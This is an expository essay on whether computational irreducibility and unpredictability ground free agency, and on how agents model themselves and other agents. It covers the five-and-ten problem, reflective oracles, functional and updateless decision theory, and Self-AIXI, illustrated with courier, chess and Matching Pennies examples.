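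Some searches have shortcuts. If a town's streets form a regular grid, each block takes 2 minutes, and the depot is three blocks east and four blocks north, we can work out without running a planner that the quickest trip there takes 14 minutes. On an irregular map, we may have to search for the quickest route.

Wolfram suggested that human decisions are irreducible and that this is why the will appears to be free. In *Free Agency and Determinism*, Krumm and Müller (2023) report the logician Selmer Bringsjord's objection that apparent freedom need not be real freedom, and note that Wolfram gave no exact definition of irreducibility. Later researchers proposed that a function $f$ is irreducible if every efficient way to calculate $f(n)$ essentially has to calculate $f(1), \ldots, f(n-1)$ first, but it isn't clear how many functions meet this condition.

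### A copy inside the forecast

Krumm and Müller think the speed of a prediction doesn't matter for freedom. In their example, a cook called John sometimes makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup because he remembers his late Canadian wife. One night, scientists scan John and his flat in perfect detail, then lock the data in a safe with a computer that simulates him and the flat. The simulation correctly shows him making the omelette. The scientists might tell John that his memories that morning had no effect on his breakfast, since the computer got the same result from the state of the flat the night before.

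According to Krumm and Müller, a process has computational sourcehood if reproducing its behaviour typically requires an almost exact simulation of all its relevant parts, however long the simulation takes. If the computer's simulation of John had to include something that corresponds to his memories, they say, then there was another copy of his reasoning in the safe, and we can still regard that reasoning as the source of his decision, whether the computer finishes before or after breakfast.

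Krumm and Müller conjecture that many processes have this property, but they have neither proved the conjecture nor found a satisfactory definition of the property. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, describes the difficulties. It considers universal computers, which can run any program from a description of it. Textbook universal computers run every program step by step, but it is easy to build one that sometimes skips steps. For example, it could recognise a program that calculates an enormous prime number, discards it and prints nothing, and stop at once, so the conjecture can't cover every program.

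It is hard to define when a computer contains a copy of a process, because the definition needs a rule for reading the copy from the computer's memory. If the rule can be complicated, even a clock counts as containing a copy of every process, because the rule can take the time as input and do the whole simulation itself. Allowing only simple rules would exclude a computer that simulates the process faithfully but keeps nearly all its memory encrypted. Krumm and Müller therefore suggest requiring that similar states of the process correspond to similar states of the computer, but they haven't found the right definition of "similar".

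Even if their conjecture is true, it doesn't distinguish choices from other processes. An exact simulation of a storm might also have to contain a copy of the storm's winds. We could use sourcehood to answer the claim that John's memories did nothing, but we would need something else, such as a comparison of options, to say that he chose.

### Does unpredictability make an agent?

In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) claims that some questions about the future behaviour of any truly autonomous system are undecidable. A type of question is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly. Turing's question of whether a program will ever stop is an example.

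An autonomous system, in this sense, has internal states that don't depend only on its current inputs. It uses these states to generate actions, and it senses and changes its environment. Azadi's first theorem is that such a system must be able to run any computer program if it aims to achieve arbitrary goals. In the proof, the system uses its environment as memory and follows the instructions of a universal computer.

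This seems to show only that some systems of this kind can run any program. A thermostat that switches the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21 appears to meet all three conditions, since at 20 degrees it has to remember whether the heater is on. But it has only two internal states and can't run a chess program. The argument therefore depends mostly on the phrase "arbitrary goals". Undecidability isn't enough for agency either. No program can tell, for every pattern in the Game of Life, whether it will eventually die out, but hardly anybody would call the grid an agent.

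In *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, Clech (2026) argues that someone doesn't have agency just because their decision is hard to compute. If a deterministic rule fixes what they do, Clech says, it makes no difference how long the rule takes to calculate. Clech's own conception of agency is incompatible with determinism, because it requires that earlier causes don't fix the act. It also requires that nobody connected with the decision has an exact forecast of it beforehand. Compatibilists can reject this conception and still agree that difficulty doesn't create agency, since a courier doesn't gain any options by comparing the same three routes more slowly.

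The preprint also makes a wider claim about P and NP, which we should treat with caution. P is, roughly, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists think the two are different, but this is a famous unsolved problem. Clech's argument that they differ runs as follows:

1. Suppose there are agents of the kind Clech describes, and that a device that silently forecasts their acts would not make them any less free.
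2. If a fast program could forecast their acts exactly, we could install it in such a device. An exact forecast would then exist beforehand, which contradicts the definition of these agents. So no fast program can do it.
3. Suppose also that each act leaves a short record that a computer can check quickly, and that no valid record exists for any other act.
4. Finding a valid record in advance is then hard, although checking one is easy, so P and NP differ.

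Clech presents this result as conditional and doesn't claim that human decisions meet the conditions. Proving that some real decisions meet them would also prove that P and NP differ, so we should expect it to be at least as hard as that problem. Neither Azadi's claim nor Clech's is settled, and both depend on definitions of agency that many people would dispute.

Weather is a more familiar example of something that is hard to predict without being an agent. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives a standard formula for how far ahead we can predict a chaotic system, in which small errors grow exponentially:

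$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\delta}{C\epsilon}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error in our measurements, $\delta$ is the largest error we will accept, $\lambda$ is the rate at which errors grow, and $C$ is a constant. Suppose that $C$ is 1, errors double every two days, and we know the temperature to within 0.001 degrees. The forecast will be wrong by one degree after about 20 days. If we measure a thousand times more accurately, we gain only another 20 days. This limit exists even if the weather is deterministic, and it is not evidence that the weather makes choices.

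### The same lunch every time

An agent can also be easy for others to predict. Lloyd and his wife used to have lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he ordered, but his wife knew what he would have because she remembered his earlier lunches, so she didn't have to simulate his brain.

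This story makes it doubtful that Lloyd's theorems explain why he felt free. They show that every general forecaster must fail or be slow in some cases, but his lunch was easy to forecast, and he could have predicted it himself from his habits. A simpler explanation is that he was thinking about the food and hadn't finished comparing the dishes.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson considers a machine that forecasts much better than Lloyd's wife. It predicts all of Alice's future choices, or gives accurate probabilities if physics makes certainty impossible, and lets her check the predictions afterwards. Aaronson thinks that Alice's free will is compatible with a universe governed by mathematical laws, but not with the existence of this machine. The diagonal argument can't rule the machine out, because Alice doesn't have to see a prediction until she has acted. Aaronson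 therefore looks for a physical obstacle, an uncertainty to which we can't even assign probabilities. In the comments on his blog post about the paper, he is willing to attribute this unpredictability to a gerbil as well.

On the search account of options, the machine does not remove any of Alice's options, since it is right only because it predicts the result of her own comparison.

Unpredictability also explains only part of what deciding feels like. *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* distinguishes a sense of leeway, in which more than one action seems open, from a sense of being the source of the action. The philosopher Terry Horgan describes the second as experiencing your hand as moved by you, not by your mental states. Not knowing what you will do may contribute to the sense of leeway, as Yudkowsky's account of the feeling of freedom suggests, but it doesn't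 explain why you feel like the source of what you do. It also doesn't explain why driving through town is one of the courier's options and having a heart attack isn't, since the courier may be unable to foresee either.

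## Searches that model themselves and other searches

The courier's planner compares routes on a map that stays the same while it plans. A chess program has a harder task, because the value of a move depends on the opponent's reply, which comes from another search. To choose well, the program has to run an approximate version of the opponent's search inside its own.

### Predicting a reply

Suppose a game lasts two moves. The program goes left or right, the opponent picks one of two replies, and the program gets a score that the opponent wants to keep low.

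| Program's move | Score after reply A | Score after reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | 2 |
| Right | 6 | 5 |

A program that looked only for the highest possible score would go left, where it could get 9. But the opponent's best reply would leave it with 2 on the left and 5 on the right, so a program that works out the opponent's replies goes right.

This calculation assumes that the opponent never makes mistakes. If the opponent picks the wrong reply with probability $q$, going left is worth $2 + 7q$ on average and going right is worth $5 + q$, so left is better when $q$ is more than a half. A program that overestimates a very weak opponent will therefore score less than it could.

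The modelling is easy here because it goes only one way. The opponent doesn't have to predict anything, because it moves last and can see what the program did. In a longer game, the program has to consider its own best answer to the opponent's best answer, and so on, but every line of play eventually ends. In chess the end is usually too far away to reach, so programs stop searching after some number of moves and estimate how good the position is.

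### When each player predicts the other

In Matching Pennies, two players, Matcher and Mismatcher, choose heads or tails at the same time. Matcher wins a dollar if the choices are the same, and Mismatcher wins it if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and that each knows the other's code. No pair of choices is stable, because the player who would lose can predict this and switch. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes, because Matcher's run of Mismatcher includes a run of Matcher, which includes another run of Mismatcher, and so on.

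A depth limit stops this regress. Suppose a player of depth 0 always chooses heads, and a player of any greater depth chooses the best response to an opponent one level shallower.

| Depth | Matcher | Mismatcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Heads | Heads |
| 1 | Heads | Tails |
| 2 | Tails | Tails |
| 3 | Tails | Heads |
| 4 | Heads | Heads |

The choices repeat every four levels. A player who reasons exactly one level deeper than the opponent always wins. If both have the same depth, Matcher wins at even depths and Mismatcher at odd ones, regardless of skill. The depth limit ensures the calculation ends, but at least one player always has a false model of the other, since they can't both be one level deeper.

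Game theorists stop the regress by letting the players choose at random. If Mismatcher plays heads with probability $q$, Matcher wins with probability $q$ by choosing heads and $1 - q$ by choosing tails. When $q$ is a half, both choices are equally good for Matcher, and the same is true for Mismatcher if Matcher tosses a fair coin. Both players tossing fair coins is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own. Each player can correctly predict the other's probabilities and still have no reason to change their own.

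Equilibrium play isn't always best against a particular opponent, though. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who notices that an opponent usually chooses rock. The player might sensibly choose paper instead of picking at random.

### The five-and-ten problem

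A search can run into similar trouble without an opponent if it models itself. In the five-and-ten problem, as Demski and Garrabrant present it, an agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The agent is a program that can read its own code and the world's code. The world's code pays the agent $5 for taking the five and $10 for taking the ten.

The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, and otherwise it takes the 10. If the agent has enough time to search, it always takes the 5, even though the 10 is worth more.

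To see why, we need to know what "if" means in the logic that the agent uses. "If A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. "If the moon is made of cheese, I get nothing" is a true sentence in this sense. Now let $S$ be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The argument is as follows:

1. Suppose that $S$ has a proof and the agent finds it.
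2. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent's code makes it take the 5.
3. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of $S$ is true. The other half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10.
4. So if $S$ has a proof, $S$ is true. The agent can prove this itself, because it has both programs' code.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if $S$ has a proof, $S$ is true" can also prove $S$.
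6. So $S$ does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5.

Step 5 relies on a surprising result. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a proof system can show "if this sentence has a proof, it is true" only for sentences that the system can prove, though we might expect a good system to show it for every sentence. For most sentences, this theorem just limits what the system can show about itself. But finding a proof of $S$ would lead the agent to make $S$ true. This is enough for step 4, and the theorem then guarantees that $S$ has a proof.

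Demski and Garrabrant admit that this sounds circular, but the logic is correct, and everything the agent proves is true. Its mistake is to treat "if I take the 10, I get 0" as a prediction of what would happen if it took the 10, when the sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take it. More thinking doesn't help, since the agent will never see any evidence against $S$.

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a related problem. It calculates the value of taking the 10 from the probability of each outcome given that it takes the 10. If it is certain that it won't take the 10, these probabilities are undefined, because calculating them means dividing zero by zero.

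People don't seem to have this difficulty. You may be sure that you will take the 10, and if asked what would happen if you took the 5, you may say something strange, such as that you would have to be blind, but you still take the 10. A formal agent can take the 5 because of a strange belief about the 10.

### Proposed repairs and their faults

The problem comes partly from how we wrote the agent, which acts on any proof that favours the 5 and takes the 10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that treats the bills alike, searches short proofs before long ones, and acts on the first proof that establishes what both actions yield. This agent takes the 10, because the proof that each action yields the value of the bill taken is very short. However, if we rewrite the world's program so that it gives the same results but is harder to analyse, that proof gets longer while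 the misleading one hardly does. The agent may then take the 5 again.

If an agent is uncertain what it will do, because its hardware might fail, it can form a definite estimate for an action it doesn't expect to take, but not necessarily a reasonable one. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path. It believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go wrong. It therefore avoids the right path, even if that path is better.

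Another repair is to have the agent, before it compares the bills, look for a proof that it won't take one of them, and take that bill if it finds one. Suppose $S$ had a proof. The world's code implies that taking the 10 brings 10, and $S$ implies that it brings 0, so the system could prove that the agent doesn't take the 10. The agent would find this proof (provided it searches a little longer for proofs of this kind than for others) and take the 10, so the system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, then $S$ has no proof, and the agent takes the 10 by comparing the bills as usual.

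This repair fails if we change the world slightly. Suppose somebody inspects the agent's reasoning and pays nothing if it took the 10 because of the contrary rule, but still pays 10 if it took the 10 after comparing the bills. The agent should then compare the bills and take the 10. But if $S$ has a proof, either the rule makes the agent take the 10, which pays 0, or the agent takes the 5, which pays 5. $S$ is true in both cases, so by Löb's theorem $S$ again has a proof, and the agent takes the 5. The rule prevents the agent from proving that it won't take the 10, but it doesn't ensure that the agent's other conclusions about the 10 are sensible.

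A third approach is to let the agent learn from experience by occasionally acting at random. If one choice in 50 is random and the agent faces the two bills 1,000 times, it will take the 10 by chance about ten times and learn that doing so gets it 10. The agent must not be able to predict when these random choices will come, or it could treat them as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule much like the contrary rule, in which an agent that is too sure of which action it will take does something else.

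One objection to learning from random trials involves an agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's code. An occasional random theft might go well for the agent, because the interviewer can't predict it or is willing to overlook a single lapse. The agent would then learn that stealing works. But if it made stealing its policy, the interviewer would see this and not hire it. Random trials show what happens when the agent does something unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing for a reason. They also don't help with decisions the agent faces only once.

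### "Could" as a provable implication

Proof search can give good results when the agent handles its proofs differently. *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), by the forum writer cousin_it, describes a deterministic agent in a deterministic world, where the agent has both its own code and the world's. The agent looks for all proofs, up to some length, of sentences of the form "if my output is A, the outcome is X". It then returns the A with the highest X.

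The example is Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one. The open box contains \$1,000. The closed box contains \$1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In the code, the prediction is another call to the agent's program. The agent easily proves that taking only the closed box brings \$1,000,000 and that taking both brings \$1,000, so it takes only the closed box.

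On this account, an agent could do something if it can prove what would follow from that output. Proof plays the role that the label "reachable" played in Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness*, and cousin_it accepts that this account can be seen as a formal version of Yudkowsky's idea. The agent can still consider outputs that it won't return, even though it has its complete source code and as much time as it wants.

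Since the agent returns only one output, most of its proofs start from a false assumption, and a false assumption can imply anything. Even so, a sound proof system never proves that an inferior action brings more than the best one. If the agent could prove that taking both boxes brings a billion dollars, it would take both boxes and get \$1,000, and its proof system would have proved something false. One reader asked why the agent can't go through this argument itself, conclude that it will take only the closed box, and then derive absurdities about taking both. It can't because the argument assumes that the proof system is consistent, and by a theorem of Gödel's, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

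The same design works in the five-and-ten problem. Even if $S$ had a proof, the agent would also have a proof that taking the 10 brings 10, and it acts on the highest figure it finds, so Step 2 of the argument fails. The agent could still take the 5 if the proof about the 10 is too long for it to find.

A subtler gap is that the argument rules out overestimating an action that the agent rejects, but not underestimating it. Another reader described a world in which action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. Suppose that, instead of looking for proofs, the agent relies on a source that assigns a probability to each sentence. The source assigns 99 per cent to "if I take action 1, I get 1" and to "if I take action 2, I get 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, so both sentences are true, the first vacuously. We therefore couldn't detect the fault by checking how often the source is right.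 In cousin_it's words, it can be "100% truthful and evil at the same time". A good estimate of an action that the agent won't take has to come from the structure of the world, as the honest proofs do.

cousin_it is also careful to say that the method explains only how an agent can consider its own alternatives. It doesn't work if the agent uses it to reason about what a different agent could do.

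### One algorithm in several places

A reader of the post asked what its method adds to a simpler one, which replaces each call to the agent with a fixed action and checks which action gives the best result. "Admittedly, not much," cousin_it replied, but the agent can
detect when a second program in the world, written differently, provably gives the same answer as it does. It can then take this into account.

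Decision theorists have built theories around this possibility. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares described in 2017, treats a choice as the output of an algorithm and evaluates each option by what would follow if the algorithm gave that output everywhere it runs. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself in the same situation, with the same payoffs as before (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, or 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player). Defecting brings more whatever the other player does, but the copy will make the same choice as the agent, so the agent can get only 3 or 1. An agent that follows functional decision theory therefore cooperates.

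An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action causes. Its choice has no effect on the copy, so it defects. An agent that follows evidential decision theory cooperates, as it would under functional decision theory, but for a different reason. It chooses the action that is evidence of the best outcome, and its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

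The three hundred couriers who share a route planner are in a similar position. If the planner assumes its answer will go to all three hundred vans instead of one, it will predict the congestion and may do better by dividing the vans among the three routes.

Exact copies are the easy case. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent should have less control over things that resemble it less, but they don't know how this would work. If the other couriers use a different planner that agrees with this one nine times out of ten, it isn't clear how much of their behaviour this planner should count as its own.

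Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, goes further by choosing a whole policy in advance. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a card game. Alice is equally likely to get a high or a low card, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Honesty gives Bob the best payoff, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks.

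Suppose Alice sees a low card. If she shows it, $p$ is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever her card is high, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she always loses 25 cents. Updateless decision theory recommends the policy she would have committed to before the deal, so she keeps even a low card hidden.

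This is hard to accept for a player who holds the low card and will play only once, because showing the card would certainly save 25 cents. A defender can reply that a player who reasons this way can't keep a secret from Bob. The two sides disagree about whether rationality applies to single actions or to policies, and the game doesn't settle that question.

Choosing policies also changes how an agent should treat forecasts of its own behaviour. If a driverless van always turns the way it is forecast to turn, either "left" or "right" would be a correct forecast, and whoever makes the forecast controls the van. The van's designers can prevent this by choosing a better pattern of responses to forecasts. However, Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent can pick the best policy in advance only if it can foresee every situation. An agent smaller than its world will sometimes think of possibilities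 that its earlier self had not considered.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

We still need a way for Matcher and Mismatcher to predict each other without running forever. Fallenstein and colleagues give both programs access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does program $M$ return 1 with probability greater than $p$?" $M$ may itself consult the same oracle. The answer must be yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is less. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

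Random answers avoid the diagonal argument, much as a forecast of one half did for the contrary van. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will return 1 more than half the time, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

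An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, can use the oracle to choose between them. Let $u(0)$ and $u(1)$ be how good the results are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent considers a program that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2},$$

asks the oracle whether this is more than a half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. In the five-and-ten problem, if we score the 5 as 0.5 and the 10 as 1, the probability for taking the 10 is 0.75. The answer is yes, and the agent takes the 10.

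Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent already has a separate program for what would happen after each action. This assumption removes the five-and-ten problem before the agent consults the oracle. The oracle instead lets the agent evaluate a world that contains other agents of the same kind.

In Matching Pennies, suppose that Mismatcher plays heads with probability $q$ and that a win is worth 1. For Matcher, the formula becomes $(q - (1 - q) + 1)/2$, which equals $q$. So Matcher queries the oracle on whether Mismatcher plays heads more than half the time, and Mismatcher queries it on whether Matcher plays tails more than half the time. If $q$ were more than a half, Matcher would always play heads and Mismatcher would then never play heads, contradicting the assumption. A value below a half leads to a similar contradiction, so both must play heads exactly half the time. All the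 randomness comes from the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

The result makes it unnecessary to follow game theorists in listing the players in advance. A player can be an ordinary part of the world, like a rock. But no computer can be a reflective oracle. At best, a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on an oracle's answers, without ever showing that they have settled.

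### Learning to predict other learners

Fallenstein and colleagues' players know the game, but players who have to learn about each other face the grain of truth problem. A Bayesian player will learn to predict an opponent if it considers the opponent's actual strategy possible. Suppose each player has a list of possible strategies and works out the best response to it. This best response may not be on the opponent's list. If we add it, the opponent's best response may change to something that isn't on the first player's list, and so on. We need a list that already contains the best responses to itself.

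Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class of strategies that includes every strategy a computer could run, as well as the best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the class. They prove that Bayesian players who know the game and play it repeatedly end up close to a Nash equilibrium. This also holds for players who don't know the game, or even that they have opponents, if they use Thompson sampling. In Thompson sampling, a player picks one hypothesis at random according to its probability, acts on it for a while, and then picks again.

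There are several earlier proofs that this kind of learning is impossible. One uses tiny random changes to the payoffs in Matching Pennies. Players are willing to randomise only if heads and tails have exactly the same value to them, and a random change will almost certainly make the two values differ. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players consider only a countable class of possibilities, which excludes such arbitrary changes, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal.

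All the players must use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. They think a shared oracle might be more reasonable for members of a common culture, and that it makes sense for a single agent that uses one oracle to predict both itself and its environment.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI, the idealised agent with no place in its own world, works out the best action at every future step. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), propose an alternative that they call Self-AIXI. It predicts what it will do later from what it has done so far, and optimises only the next action:

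$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a).$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $\xi$ is the agent's mixture of beliefs about the environment, and $\zeta$ is its mixture of beliefs about its own policy. $Q$ is the reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. Each improved choice becomes part of the history, so the agent comes to expect such improvements from itself.

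A courier could plan this way. Suppose the town route takes 35 minutes, and the ring road takes 25 if the courier leaves at the right exit and 55 if not. A courier who expects to miss the exit half the time will expect the ring road to take 40 minutes, and will drive through town. Once on the ring road, the courier would compare the exits and choose the right one, but a courier who never goes there may never learn this about themselves.

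Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's, under an assumption that rules out cases like this one. The assumption, which they call being "sensible off-policy", is roughly that the agent's predicted behaviour isn't much further from optimal after actions it doesn't take than after actions it does. They conjecture that this normally holds. A good self-model might well satisfy the assumption, because a courier who chooses sensibly at every other junction could expect to choose sensibly at the exit. In experiments with practical approximations of the two agents, the self-predicting one did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

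The proof also requires the agent's actual policy to be among those it considers possible. Catt and colleagues didn't construct a class of policies that meets this requirement. Wyeth and colleagues later constructed one using reflective oracles, but they note that nobody has shown the off-policy assumption to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, while the agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combine them. Each of these agents' hypotheses describes a complete universe that produces both the agent's actions and its observations, so the agent's choice can be evidence about everything else. The paper compares this to AI systems built on models that predict actions and observations in one sequence.

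Suppose such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma and gives probability $w$ to universes in which the other player always makes the same choice. In the rest, the other player tosses a coin. Cooperating is then worth $1.5 + 1.5w$ on average, and defecting is worth $3 - 2w$. The agent cooperates if $w$ is greater than $3/7$, or about 43 per cent, so it can cooperate without playing against an exact copy of itself or having access to anyone's code.

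Beliefs of this kind follow from preferring simple hypotheses. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it needs little more than 1,000 bits for both, while two unrelated programs of that length need 2,000. The paper proves that, under a prior based on description length, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

If the agent gives the true universe some positive probability, its predictions converge on the truth. Agents that meet this condition come close to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each acts as well as it can given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. To show that agents with very broad beliefs can meet the condition, the paper constructs a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. The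 predictor is an alternative to reflective oracles and, like them, could not be run exactly on any computer.

The agent must also give every possible action some probability, which the paper calls a "grain of uncertainty". This avoids dividing zero by zero, and the agent can do it by including one completely random universe among its hypotheses. But it doesn't fully solve the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent gives 99 per cent to a universe in which it always takes the 5 and gets \$5, and 1 per cent to a universe in which everything is random and each bill pays \$0 or \$8 with equal probability. Taking the 10 would prove it was in the random universe, so it expects \$4 from the 10 and about \$5 from the 5. It therefore keeps taking the 5 and predicts the results very well, but never tests its wrong estimate for the 10. This prior is deliberately bad, and a broader one would include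 universes in which the agent takes the 10 and gets \$10. Still, learning to predict what it does and sees doesn't guarantee that the agent has good estimates for actions it avoids.

### Self-reference in models

Wentworth argues that the physical world is, at the lowest level, one large network of causes and effects in which nothing refers to anything. Self-reference appears only when something inside the world makes a compressed model of it. Because the modeller is part of the world, a complete model has to include the modeller and therefore the model itself.

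In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a mapmaker wants to draw the final route of an unfinished road, but the builders will look at the map and build the road somewhere else. No map can be accurate, but nothing strange happens physically. Somebody puts ink on paper, light from the paper reaches the builders' eyes, and they lay the road a little further north. The five-and-ten agent is similar, since its computer goes through a list of proofs and prints "5" without any circularity in the circuits.

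A model can refer to itself without containing an infinite series of smaller copies. It can include an instruction to consult the model again, as a program can call itself, and follow that instruction only as far as a question requires. This makes a self-model small enough to store, but some questions may still lead to endless calls, as happens when Matcher tries to run Mismatcher.

An agent could avoid all this by treating itself as a black box with no describable contents. Wentworth decides against this because information about our own workings is sometimes useful. For example, a person who sees a scan of their own brain should be able to learn something from it.

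His point explains why self-reference isn't a paradox in physics, but not how to build the model. Emmy has to decide using a compressed model of a world that includes her, and that model still needs a sensible prediction of what would happen if she took the bill she leaves behind.

### Does an agent need a self-model?

The main reasons for calling an ordinary chess program an agent were that it compares moves, responds to what its opponent does, and would find different moves if somebody gave it new rules. None of these requires a self-model, and the program has no representation of its code, its computer or the fact that it is playing.

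The program does model itself in a thin sense, because its search tree includes its own later moves, but it predicts those moves crudely. If it looks six moves ahead, it predicts the move it will make after this one using only the few moves that remain in the tree. When it reaches that position, it will look six moves ahead again and may choose differently. The program plays well even though it models itself as a weaker player than it is.

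A self-model becomes useful when the result depends on something about the agent besides its moves. A program playing a timed game has to allow for how long its own search will take, and so does the courier comparing routes at the kerb. An agent needs a much better self-model when an interviewer reads its code or an opponent runs a copy of it. An agent without a self-model will do badly in such cases, but it is still an agent, just as a chess program is still an agent when it does badly in an unfamiliar opening.

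A self-model isn't enough either. A printer can estimate how many more pages it will print before its ink runs out, which is a model of its own future behaviour. But it has no options to compare, because it prints whatever somebody sends it.
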